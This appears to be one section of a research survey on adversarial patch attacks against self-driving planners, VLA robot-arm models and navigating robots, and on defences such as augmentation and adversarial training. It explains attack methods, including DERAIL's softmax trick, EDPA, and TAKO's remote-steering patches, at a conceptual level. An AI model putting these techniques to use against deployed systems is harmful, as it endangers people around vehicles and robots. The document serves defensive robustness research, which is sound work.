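Random masks in training helped this network a little on their own, but they lowered a smaller network's accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 70.0%. The rule helped little without the training, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. Combining the two worked best for both networks. The attack accuracies come from single training runs, and the attacker optimised each patch against the network without the rule. The certified 60.0% doesn't depend on how the patch was optimised, since it holds for any single patch of that size in any position.

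Training on bad cases found by search works better than training on random ones, even for defenses that prove robustness through a vote among predictions. PatchCleanser was originally trained with random cutout. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that placing the cutouts where they cause the largest errors lets the defense certify many more images.

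The guarantee has practical drawbacks. The defender must assume a maximum patch size in advance. Larger patches require larger masks, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out, and larger masks hide more of the sign. The traffic-sign system can also need up to 666 passes through the network for one image. *MRCert* (2026) describes a scheme that needs less computation, which uses one round of masks and raises a warning if any masked answer differs from the original. But an attacker can set off the warning constantly, and Xiang and colleagues note that a car without a human driver has nobody to take over when that happens.

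## Driving planners that use cameras

A driving planner turns camera images into steering commands or a path for the car. The evidence that augmentation protects planners against patches is weak, and it comes mainly from one planner, GTRS-Aug. In a test of about 12 scenes, GTRS-Aug lost less performance than three other planners, but in a much larger test it lost more than two of them did.

### Lines on the road and billboards beside it

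Early attacks targeted networks that compute steering directly from an image. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) optimised a single image for a billboard over several videos of drives past it. They printed the image at six feet by four feet, then filmed it from a car driven by a person. A steering network computed an angle for each frame of the new video.

The billboards designed to steer the car left changed the network's steering angle by an average of 8.9 degrees in sun, 4.9 under cloud and 26.4 at dusk. For those designed to steer it right, the changes were 15.5, 11.4 and 8.5 degrees, so the effect was largest at dusk for one design and smallest for the other. The printed billboards had between 32% and 77% of the effect predicted from the training videos. The network never controlled the car, so these results don't show whether a self-driving car would have left its lane.

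Zhou and colleagues also made an early claim that augmentation helps. In digital tests on four networks, Dave_V3 had the smallest steering errors, which they credited to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and to augmentation that cropped the images to the road. But cropping removes most of a roadside billboard from the image rather than training the network to cope with it. Dave_V3 also had fewer layers than the original design, and nobody tested these differences separately.

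In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) tested attacks while a network controlled the car. They painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator to attack two driving networks supplied with it, one trained by imitating human drivers and the other by trial and error. A program tried combinations of position, angle and spacing for two parallel lines. Some patterns made the car leave its lane or crash, most easily on right turns. The lines seemed to produce the same activity in the network as a barrier common on left turns, which may be why the car swung left.

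A longer version of the study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* by Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), used the results of earlier trials to choose the next pattern. This found more successful attacks than random search, though random search also found some. The patterns had only two to four adjustable numbers, so training on random lines could easily cover most of them and might work well, as random roof objects did for lidar, but neither study tried it.

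The imitation network had trained from randomly shifted starting positions. Boloor and colleagues credit this augmentation for the car's ability to steer back after a painted line pushed it off course on a straight road. The recovery made one version of the attack unreliable, because that version searched for the largest sum of steering angles, and steering one way and then back adds up to very little. In 600 runs chosen by that search, the car entered the opposite lane only 1% of the time. The attack still succeeded when the search looked for the largest absolute difference from normal steering, with the car entering the opposite lane 77.3% of the time.

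### How a planner picks a path

Many newer planners choose from a list of possible paths. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) used a method called DERAIL to attack four such planners: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. They ran the tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city driving.

Each planner combines images from the front, left and right cameras into a top-down map of features. It also has a fixed set of candidate trajectories, each giving the car's position and heading at a series of future moments. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, which it refines slightly, and the GTRS versions have thousands. A part of the network called the scoring head scores each candidate using the features. The planner picks the candidate with the highest score, and no separate rule checks whether that path would hit something.

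Suppose the car is approaching a slow van. The planner scores braking at 5.0 and keeping speed at 4.8, so it brakes. A patch on the back of the van lowers the score for braking by 0.15 and raises the score for keeping speed by 0.10. Keeping speed now scores higher, at 4.90 to 4.85, so the car drives into the van even though the scores have hardly changed.

The difference between the two scores is called the margin, $m$. Let $\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$ be the size of the change that the patch causes in the features, and suppose that a change of this size can move any score by at most $L\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$. The safe score can then fall by that amount while the unsafe one rises by the same amount, so the choice can change only if

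$$2L\lVert\Delta Z\rVert\ge m .$$

Bouzidi and colleagues prove that a feature change below this limit can't switch the choice. They also describe a larger change as sufficient to switch it, but their proof doesn't establish this, because a larger change may move the scores in a direction that leaves the choice the same.

They also argue that a long list of candidates is easier to attack because it contains more unsafe paths that score nearly as well as the best one. Their results don't clearly support this. GTRS-Dense has the longest list, with 16,384 candidates, but its performance dropped the least when the attacker could change every pixel from the front camera. It also combines several safety predictions in its scores, which may have outweighed the effect of the longer list.

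### How DERAIL builds a patch

Picking the highest score gives an attacker no guide to adjusting the patch, because the path stays exactly the same until the choice suddenly switches. DERAIL therefore replaces the chosen path with a weighted average of all the candidates:

$$\hat{\tau}=\sum_{v}p_v\,\tau^{(v)},\qquad p_v=\frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}} .$$

Here $\tau^{(v)}$ is candidate $v$, $\ell_v$ is its score and $p_v$ is its weight. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the candidate with the highest score. The average path changes smoothly with the patch, so a program can calculate how to adjust each pixel. In the tests, the planner picked a single candidate as usual.

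The program adjusts the patch to make the average path speed up straight ahead, swing sideways or brake abruptly. It doesn't need the correct path to do this. The push to speed up straight ahead caused the most collisions. Removing it from a digital version of the attack lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 63% to 41%.

Bouzidi and colleagues used EOT to optimise a new patch for each planner and each driving log (a recording of one drive). They had full access to the planner and tested each patch on the same scenes they had used to make it. These conditions favour the attacker. The program pastes the patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away, and scales it to half the vehicle's height and width in the image. They never printed a patch, and the printed patches in earlier experiments often lost much of their effect.

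NAVSIM also simplifies the driving. The planner receives one set of images and chooses a path, and a program simulates the car following that path among recorded traffic. On a real road, the planner would keep receiving new images and updating its path. That would give it chances to recover, as the car in CARLA did, but also expose it to the patch repeatedly.

### Two tests with different rankings

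The table shows the percentage by which each attack lowered a planner's average score, which combines safety, progress and comfort. A negative percentage means the score rose. The larger patch test used half of the benchmark's 136 test logs. In the digital attack, the attacker could change every pixel from the front camera by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and optimised a new change for each scene.

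| Planner | Optimised patch, one log | Random patch, one log | Optimised patch, many logs | Random patch, many logs | Digital attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 18.5 | 9.5 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 60.0 |
| GTRS-DP | 15.2 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 80.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | 10.2 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 72.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | 26.2 | −1.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 39.8 |

On the single log, GTRS-Aug lost the least. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that augmentation had partly protected its image encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. They add that it did not protect against the digital attack. Nor did it protect GTRS-Aug in the larger patch test, where GTRS-Aug lost more than twice as much as GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense.

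The single log is too small to rank the planners. Its collision rates are all multiples of 8.33%, or one in twelve, which suggests it contained about 12 scenes. If so, the optimised patch caused one extra collision for GTRS-Aug, two each for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP, and three for GTRS-Dense. A collision that is the car's fault reduces that scene's score to zero, so these few collisions explain most of the differences in the table. One more collision would have put GTRS-Aug roughly level with DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP.

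Even the random patch seems to have caused one extra collision for DiffusionDrive on this log, raising its rate from 16.7% to 25%, although Bouzidi and colleagues write that random patches left collision rates unchanged for all four planners. Their larger test supports their general point much better, since random patches changed no planner's average score by more than 0.5%. Covering part of a vehicle with an unfamiliar pattern therefore did little harm on average, and most of the damage came from optimising the pattern. In the lidar experiments, by contrast, ordinary objects on the roof already hid many cars. Because random patches did so little harm to the camera planners, training with them has less to fix.

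The larger test shows why clean performance matters as well. The table gives collision rates in per cent.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

GTRS-DP lost the smallest share of its score, but it had already collided in 9.3% of scenes without the patch. GTRS-Aug collided slightly less often with the patch than GTRS-DP did without it, so GTRS-Aug would still be the better choice for a car, even though the patch affected it much more. GTRS-Dense was the safest of the four both with and without the patch.

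The reported attack success rates are less informative, because an attack counts as successful if it lowers the score at all. By this definition, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time and optimised patches 51% to 69%. For GTRS-Aug, the rates were 48% with random patches and 51% with optimised ones, even though the optimised patches did far more damage on average.

### How much stronger could the patches be?

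The optimised patches failed to lower GTRS-Aug's score about half the time, even on the scenes used to make them. This suggests that the attack was far from the strongest possible, so a stronger patch could change the ranking again.

Bouzidi and colleagues say patches did less damage than digital attacks because one patch has to work in many frames, but another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the reason. They optimised a single faint change to the whole front image and applied it to every frame. On a smaller set of logs, this lowered GTRS-DP's score by 75.6%, about as much as using a new change for each frame, and GTRS-Aug's by 50.8%. The patches probably did less damage mainly because they covered only a small part of the image. A larger or better-placed patch might therefore lower GTRS-DP's score by much more than 2.9%.

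The attack's goal also mattered in digital attacks, as it had for the lines in CARLA. An attack designed only to disturb DiffusionDrive's image features left the planner's score unchanged, while DERAIL lowered it by 60%. The same feature attack lowered GTRS-Aug's score by 23%, compared with 73% for DERAIL. Testing with only the feature attack could have made DiffusionDrive seem immune and GTRS-Aug fairly robust.

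Filtering images with colour changes, smoothing or added noise before they reached the planner reduced GTRS-Aug's loss from a digital attack only from 65% to between 60% and 63%. Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive more, reducing its loss from 58% to 33%. The filters were applied at run time, so these results do not show what training on such changes would achieve.

### What GTRS-Aug learned from

GTRS-Aug's training included no patches. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes its augmentation as horizontal rotations of the camera view, with the correct answers adjusted to match, and mentions no random textures, lighting, noise or objects. The rotations were meant to help the planner cope with changes of viewpoint, particularly in a harder benchmark that includes computer-generated scenes. *DriveSuprim* (2025) uses rotations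 similarly to create more examples of difficult turns.

There is no obvious reason why rotating the view should stop a patch on a vehicle, since the vehicle and the patch move across the image together. The planner must still respond strongly to the vehicle to avoid hitting it. Rotation might make the planner less sensitive to exactly where a pattern appears, but EOT already optimizes the patch for such shifts.

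GTRS-Aug also differs from the other planners in ways unrelated to augmentation. During training, an extra module learned to compare the most promising candidate paths more carefully. Part of its training signal came from a slowly updated copy of the same model, a method called self-distillation. These differences could have widened the margins between safe and unsafe paths, which would make the planner harder to attack even without rotations.

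GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also differ in their lists of candidates. GTRS-Aug trained on 8,192 trajectories, while GTRS-Dense trained on 16,384 and randomly ignored half of them in each batch. GTRS-DP is harder to compare because accounts of it differ. Li, Yao and colleagues describe it as a generator that proposes new paths for the other versions to score, while Bouzidi and colleagues describe it as a standalone planner with 4,096 candidates and a single score for how closely each path imitates human driving.

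It is uncertain whether the rotations help even in ordinary driving. GTRS-Aug scored 43.4 out of 100 on the harder benchmark, while a baseline with the same type of image encoder, image size and candidate list scored 40.6. But GTRS-Aug has both the rotations and the extra training module, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The best GTRS-Dense version in the same comparison also scored 43.4, without the rotations.

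Bouzidi and colleagues found that digital changes optimised against GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-Aug's score by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changes transferred between GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense lowered their scores by 0.07 to 0.09. They attribute GTRS-Aug's resistance to augmentation and self-distillation. But changes optimised against GTRS-Aug worked very well on GTRS-Aug itself and had little effect on GTRS-Dense, lowering its score from 0.86 to 0.84. A simpler explanation is that GTRS-Aug works differently enough from the other two that attacks transfer poorly in both directions.

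### The missing comparison

No driving study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained matched versions of one planner, one with randomization and one with adversarial training, and then tested both against adaptive attacks, although such a study could easily have been overlooked. None of the four planners in the DERAIL experiments had adversarial training, so the results can't be used to compare the two methods.

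The closest work is *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), which trains two planners, UniAD and VAD, with optimised noise added to their internal signals, such as those used to detect objects and predict motion. For VAD, it compares this method with ordinary training and several other kinds of adversarial training, but not with training on random noise. The comparison uses digital attacks, which change pixels directly instead of placing a patch in the scene.

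GTRS-Aug and its baseline would be a good starting point for the missing experiment because they already share much of their design. Researchers could train three versions of the baseline on equal training budgets: one with rotations alone, one with random patches on vehicles and one with optimised patches on vehicles. They would then attack each version adaptively, on logs not used to make the patches. A fourth version, with the extra training module but no rotations, would show whether that module explains any of GTRS-Aug's resistance.

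## Robot arms: image augmentation against training on optimised patches

One experiment on robot arms makes part of the comparison that driving research lacks. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) retrained the same robot model separately with photometric augmentation and with optimised patches, using equal training budgets. Photometric augmentation gave no protection, while training on optimised patches restored much of the lost performance. But they did not train a model on random patches or optimise new patches against the retrained models.

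The experiments in this section test VLA models or similar policies, nearly always in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, objects and goal, and the Long suite contains longer tasks with several steps.

### Models that already trained on varied images

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with an improved fine-tuning method, are the models that appear most often. Both learned from recordings made in different places and under different lighting. OpenVLA's training data include BridgeData V2, which has 60,096 robot recordings from 24 environments. The versions released for LIBERO also require the user to crop each image to its centre before giving it to the model. Developers usually do this when they have trained a model on random crops, so these versions were probably trained with some augmentation too.

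*When Robots Obey the Patch* reports that a model trained on more varied tasks was easier to attack. Patches optimised against OpenVLA lowered the average success rate of four OpenVLA-OFT models, each fine-tuned on one suite of tasks, from 97% to 43.5%. A single model fine-tuned on all four suites fell from 98.3% to 5.8%. The study compared these models under seven attacks, each optimised once on simulated images and once on real recordings, and the model with broader training did worse in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Training on more tasks differs from training under random textures or lighting, and the models may differ in other ways, but the result does not support the idea that variety in general makes a model harder to attack.

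### Random and optimised patches

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA), which Wu and colleagues later used. A VLA model's visual encoder divides an image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called an embedding. EDPA adjusts a patch to make the embeddings differ as much as possible from those of the same image without the patch, and to change how closely they match the words of the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model's, and one patch has to work across many images and tasks.

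Other papers used different attacks and random controls. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the pixels of an optimised patch, which kept its colours but destroyed its pattern. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) laid a 25 cm patch on the simulated table, beneath the object the robot had to move. The simulator drew the patch in perspective, and the arm and the object could cover it. Most of the other tests pasted the patch directly into the camera image, covering about 5% of it.

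The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Figures are averages over the four suites unless the row names one.

| Model | Test | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Xu and colleagues | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 76.5 | 71.7 | 0.5 |
| OpenVLA | Zhu and colleagues | 68.8 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Wu and colleagues, Long | 54.2 | 24.2 | 0.8 |
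| OpenVLA-OFT | Xu and colleagues | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Liu and colleagues | 96.3 | 87.5 | 49.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Wu and colleagues, Long | 91.0 | 80.0 | 9.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Wu and colleagues, Goal | 94.0 | 95.0 | 20.0 |
| π0 | Xu and colleagues | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 |
| π0 | Liu and colleagues | 93.0 | 76.3 | 24.3 |

Optimised patches did far more damage than random ones in nearly every test, just as optimised textures did in *Tex3D*.

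The drop in performance from a random patch varies widely, from nothing to 30 percentage points for OpenVLA alone. The patch's position probably explains part of this variation. In the two tests where OpenVLA lost less than five points, the researchers placed the patches where they did not cover objects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may occasionally have hidden something important.

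Liu and colleagues show that a patch's effect depends heavily on its position. FastWAM, the model they optimised their patch against, completed 35% of tasks when the patch lay beneath the object and 76% to 85% when they moved it to three other places on the table. A random patch beneath the object lowered FastWAM's success to 62%, so it did more harm than the optimised patch did in those other places. Beneath the object, the random patch did more than half as much damage as the optimised one for FastWAM, and between an eighth and a quarter as much for the four other models they tested.

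A random patch beneath an object only changes the tabletop's texture. Training on varied textures helped simulated arms cope with such changes, so domain randomization should recover much of the performance lost to random patches. It is less clear how it would recover the rest.

An attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to move by changing where the patch is placed. Liu and colleagues tested this on six tasks with two objects each, placing the patch beneath the second object. The five models completed 10 of 300 runs with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with another. In about nine out of ten failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this test with a random patch.

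### Would more camera views help?

Xu and colleagues noticed that the patches they optimised looked somewhat like robot arms. They suggest that the visual encoders had overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image because most recordings come from a fixed camera facing it. In their tests, π0 withstood EDPA better than OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute this to π0's early training on images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which made its data more varied.

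If they are right, training with more camera positions could make a model harder to attack. However, π0 was the less robust of the two models in Liu and colleagues' tests, where its success fell to 24% and OpenVLA-OFT's only to 49%. Xu and colleagues optimised patches against each model's own encoder, while Liu and colleagues optimised theirs against FastWAM, so π0's apparent robustness depends on the attack. Neither experiment trained the same model with and without wrist images, so neither isolated their effect.

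### A printed patch on a real arm

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. Their attack uses only the first frames of a run, 40 by default. It finds the part of the image where the model's attention is strongest and optimises a patch for that region. In simulation, this took less than a minute on one graphics card.

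They printed the patch 18 cm wide and mounted it in the workspace, roughly facing an overhead camera. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These losses are large for a printed patch, since patches in some earlier experiments lost much of their effect when printed. However, the conditions favoured the attack because neither the camera nor the patch moved. A camera on the arm's wrist would have viewed the patch from changing angles, which is why some attackers use three-dimensional objects instead.

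Wang and colleagues did not test a random printed patch. In simulation, random patches placed away from objects lowered OpenVLA's performance by less than five points, so an unfamiliar patch on the table is unlikely to explain losses of 50 and 60 points. Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates.

### Damage that outlasts the patch

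Wu and colleagues also studied the effect of removing the patch partway through a run. A robot's mistakes change where its arm is and what its camera records next, so the harm can continue after the patch is gone.

OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time, called a chunk, and five chunks last two seconds. Wu and colleagues counted chunks from the moment the patch began to affect the robot's actions. They set that moment at the first of two checks in a row where the patch changed the planned actions more than random patches did in 95% of measurements. They then saved the state of the simulation, removed the patch and let the original model continue with the same number of steps left. They also saved details that the simulator's standard save files left out, such as the gripper's internal command, because these could change the next action.

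The patch might do lasting damage simply because it causes larger errors. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran the robot without a patch and added random errors to its actions, each as large as the error the patch had caused at the same moment. In another version, the errors all pointed in the same direction throughout the run. The table shows how often the model completed the task after five chunks of each disturbance.

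| Disturbance before the model continued | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Errors of the same size, random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors of the same size, one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The patch moved the arm into positions from which the model rarely finished in time. Every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no objects left the workspace. Wu and colleagues could not identify what made those positions so difficult. Neither the size of the errors nor a steady push in one direction explains most of the patch's effect.

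In the linear example, an optimised patch did more harm only because it moved the score further. With a robot arm, random errors do much less harm than errors of the same size caused by an optimised patch, because the robot can correct most of the random ones over the following seconds.

### Photometric augmentation against optimised patches

For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT by training a small set of additional weights, a common way to reduce the compute needed to fine-tune a large model. They tested four training methods, each with the same number of images and training steps, and ran each with three random seeds.

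The photometric method changed the appearance of images from successful demonstrations. The simplest adversarial method pasted one of three optimised patches at a random position in such images. Two other methods put the patches on images from runs that an attack had already disturbed, and taught the model to act as the original model would have without the patch. One used only states from one chunk into the attack, and the other used states from one, two and five chunks in.

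The test used three new patches, which Wu and colleagues had optimised with the same attack but with different recordings and seeds. Each run started with the original weights and switched to the retrained weights one or five chunks after the patch began to take effect. The patch stayed in view until the end of the run. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over seeds.

| Training | Long, one chunk | Long, five chunks | Long, no patch | Goal, one chunk | Goal, five chunks | Goal, no patch |
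|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 7.7 | 7.7 | 93.3 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 96.7 |
| Photometric augmentation | 7.7 | 7.7 | 91.1 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 98.9 |
| Patches on demonstrations | 48.7 | 21.8 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| Patches on disturbed runs, one chunk | 41.0 | 21.8 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 40.5 | 98.9 |
| Patches on disturbed runs, several lengths | 47.4 | 20.5 | 93.3 | 88.1 | 39.3 | 98.9 |

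Photometric augmentation made no measurable difference. With each of the three seeds, the retrained models completed 2 of the 26 attacked episodes on Long and 6 of the 28 on Goal, the same numbers as without retraining. Retraining did change the models slightly, since their success without a patch varied between seeds. Wu and colleagues do not specify how strong the photometric changes were, so stronger ones might have had some effect, although changing an image's brightness does not train a model to handle patches.

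Training on optimised patches helped a great deal. A model retrained on demonstrations with the patches pasted on completed about 13 of the 26 attacked episodes on Long and 24 of the 28 on Goal when it took over after one chunk. The exact percentages are uncertain with such small samples, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. Retraining did not clearly reduce clean performance, since each clean figure comes from 30 episodes and one episode changes it by 3.3 points.

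The three adversarial methods performed about equally well, so a developer would not need to run attacks in the simulator to collect disturbed states. Pasting a few patches into existing recordings worked just as well, and this is ordinary data augmentation except for the content of the patches.

Waiting five chunks cut the benefit by half or more. By then, the arm was often in a position from which the original model could not recover even with no patch present. The delay matters mainly for defences that must detect an attack before they react. A developer who retrains a model before delivering it would use the new weights from the first frame, so the results after one chunk are a better estimate of the benefit, and may still be too low.

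### Would random patches have worked as well?

Photometric augmentation is a weak baseline because it contains no patches. Training on patches with random content would be a much fairer one. In the lidar experiment, random objects worked almost as well as optimised ones, so some of the benefit that Wu and colleagues measured could come from training on any kind of patch.

Their results on Goal suggest that familiarity with patches doesn't explain all of the benefit. OpenVLA-OFT completed 95% of tasks there with a random patch and 94% without one. If unfamiliarity alone had caused the failures, the random patch should have caused some too. Yet retraining on optimised patches raised success under attack from 21% to 86%. This argument has the same weakness as it did for lidar, because an unfamiliar patch could bring the model close to failure without causing it. On Long, where the random patch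 lowered success by 11 points, familiarity might explain more of the benefit.

This would be easy to test because Wu and colleagues' simplest adversarial method already pastes patches into recorded images. A researcher would only have to replace the three optimised patches with random ones.

The test was also easier on the defence than a real attack would be. All the patches came from the same attack on the same original model, whereas an adaptive attacker would search for a different weakness in the retrained one. If EDPA patches tend to look like robot arms, as Xu and colleagues found, the new patches may have closely resembled the three used in training, and the retrained model may have learned mainly to ignore that appearance.

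Retraining alone does not explain the improvement here, although it did weaken an old attack on the lidar detector. The photometric models had the same amount of retraining, and the patches worked on them as well as before.

Wu and colleagues also did not print any patches or test larger ones. A model that withstands small patches may still fail against larger ones. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, increasing a patch from 5% to 10% of the image lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average success from 61.5% to 20.8%.

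### Retraining only the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues had already proposed a defence that retrains OpenVLA's visual encoder and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It looks for an encoder $E$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(x')-E_0(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

$E_0$ is the original encoder, $x$ is a clean image and $x'$ is the same image with a patch. The term with $x$ keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the originals, so the rest of the model can still use them. The term with $x'$ trains the encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings when a patch is present.

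During training, the program improves the patch slightly before each encoder update and resets it to random noise every 1,000 updates, so the encoder trains on patches at every stage from noise to well optimised.

The table gives OpenVLA's success rate in per cent, averaged over the four suites. UADA and UPA, earlier attacks designed for OpenVLA, push the robot's actions or direction of movement away from the correct ones.

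| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Random noise | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| UPA | 2.6 | 38.6 |
| UADA | 2.6 | 21.7 |

Retraining removed almost all the damage from random patches but less than half of the damage from EDPA. The improvement under EDPA was 34 points, more than the 21 points the original model lost to random patches, so the encoder probably learned more than to tolerate unfamiliar squares. Testing a defence with random patches alone can be misleading, because the retrained model would look almost perfectly robust despite its remaining failures under EDPA.

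Results also varied widely between suites. Under EDPA, the retrained model completed 61% of tasks on Spatial but only 9% on Long, where a single lasting error can spoil a long sequence of steps. Retraining protected the model only partly against other attacks. EDPA had been the most damaging attack on the original model, but UADA did more damage to the retrained one, leaving it with 3% success on Long.

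Xu and colleagues don't say in the main paper whether they optimised new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old patches, the figures for all three attacks could be too high. They also did not train an encoder on random patches alone, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of optimising the patches from the benefit of including patches at all.

### The cost of training and the alternative of filtering

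*When Robots Obey the Patch* describes adversarial training of large VLA models as prohibitive in practice, because it would need huge amounts of data and computation and could make the models worse at their tasks. That may be true of training a whole model against a constantly improving attacker, but lighter versions have proved practical. Wu and colleagues retrained on 3,737 images for Long and 2,538 for Goal, and neither their method nor Xu and colleagues' reduced clean performance much. Nobody has established whether such light training would survive an adaptive attack.

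Filtering the images requires no retraining, but simple filters give little protection. Wang and colleagues' patches made OpenVLA fail in 81% of simulated runs without a filter, 79% with JPEG compression and 80% with blur.

RECLAIM, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose, is more selective. It finds regions that attract the model's attention but do not contain the robot itself. It covers or blurs each region and keeps the edit if the model's attention moves elsewhere. This raised OpenVLA's success under UADA from zero to 52.9%. It also doubled the average time per decision, and success on clean Long tasks fell from 50% to 30%, probably because the filter sometimes removed something needed for the task. Zhu and colleagues report no attack designed against RECLAIM. An attacker who knew how it worked could try to make a patch that changes the robot's actions while attracting less attention.

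## Navigating robots and agents that move to get a better view

A navigating robot's camera records an adversarial patch from many distances and angles as the robot passes it, so the attacker needs a pattern that works across those views. But movement can also help the attacker because, as with robot arms, one mistake changes what the camera records next and can lead to more mistakes.

Unlike a fixed camera, a defender that moves can also look again from somewhere else. Two related systems do this, one trained with random patches and the other with optimised ones. In both, the extra views mattered much more than the patches used in training.

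### Two attacks on real robots

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a printed patch to attack a camera-guided toy robot. They report that the attack worked despite inaccurate printing and varied viewing angles. To their knowledge, this was the first attack on a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

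In their digital attacks, Pan and colleagues also showed how to attack a policy without access to its weights. The attacker slightly raises and then lowers one input value and compares the policy's outputs, which takes two queries per value. For a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, a single adjustment would take about 55,000 queries. Their method needs far fewer because it tests a random sample of pixels and then explores only the neighbours of the influential ones. The work gives no evidence on whether randomized training would have stopped the printed patch.

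Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, went further and steered robots to places of their own choosing. Their attack, TAKO, targets diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them over several steps into a short sequence of actions, guided by the camera image. The attacker prepares four patches, for forward, backward, left and right. The patch $\delta_c$ for direction $c$ minimises

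$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\sigma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d_c}(o,\delta_c)\Big].$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $H$ is the number of planned actions, and $\hat a_{t,d_c}$ is the movement planned for step $t$ along the axis $d_c$. The sign $\sigma_c$ is 1 or −1, depending on which way along that axis the attacker wants the robot to go. For example, the patch for "left" pushes the planned movement as far left as possible on average over many scenes. During the attack, a person watches the robot and switches between patches with a keyboard.

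On a real wheeled robot, an iRobot Create 3, the patches steered the robot in the intended direction 75% to 97% of the time, depending on how the policy generated its actions. In a simulated indoor environment, the rate was 66% to 70%. The operators still steered the robots to their targets in every trial of every setting, because they could correct a wrong move with the next patch. Without this intervention, the robots almost never reached those targets.

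The robot was physical, but a program overlaid the patch on the camera image at a fixed position, where it covered a quarter of the picture. The attacker therefore needed access to the camera feed, and the robot's movement never made the patch smaller, tilted it or put it in shadow. The experiment shows how much control an attacker can gain from a modest, repeated effect on the robot, but not whether a sticker on a wall could produce that effect.

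The four tasks differed in the robot, the environment, the image encoder and the type of action, but not in the amount of visual variation during training, so the results can't show whether domain randomization would have helped. It might not have, because Yin and colleagues optimised each patch over images from the victim's training distribution, which would have included any random textures or lighting.

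### Choosing the next view

In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to move its camera before settling on an answer. Their system, EAD, has two parts:

$$(\hat y_t,\,b_t)=f(o_t,\,b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t).$$

At step $t$, the perception network $f$ takes the new image $o_t$ and $b_{t-1}$, a summary of the earlier images, and produces an answer $\hat y_t$ and an updated summary $b_t$. The policy $\pi$ then uses $b_t$ to choose the next camera rotation, $a_t$.

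The main test was face recognition in simulation. The attacker wears patterned glasses to pass as a particular person (impersonation) or to avoid recognition (dodging). EAD takes four views, turning the camera by up to about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down. These limits stop EAD from finding an angle that hides the glasses. An existing face-recognition network extracts features from each image, and training changes only the parts that combine the views and choose the next one.

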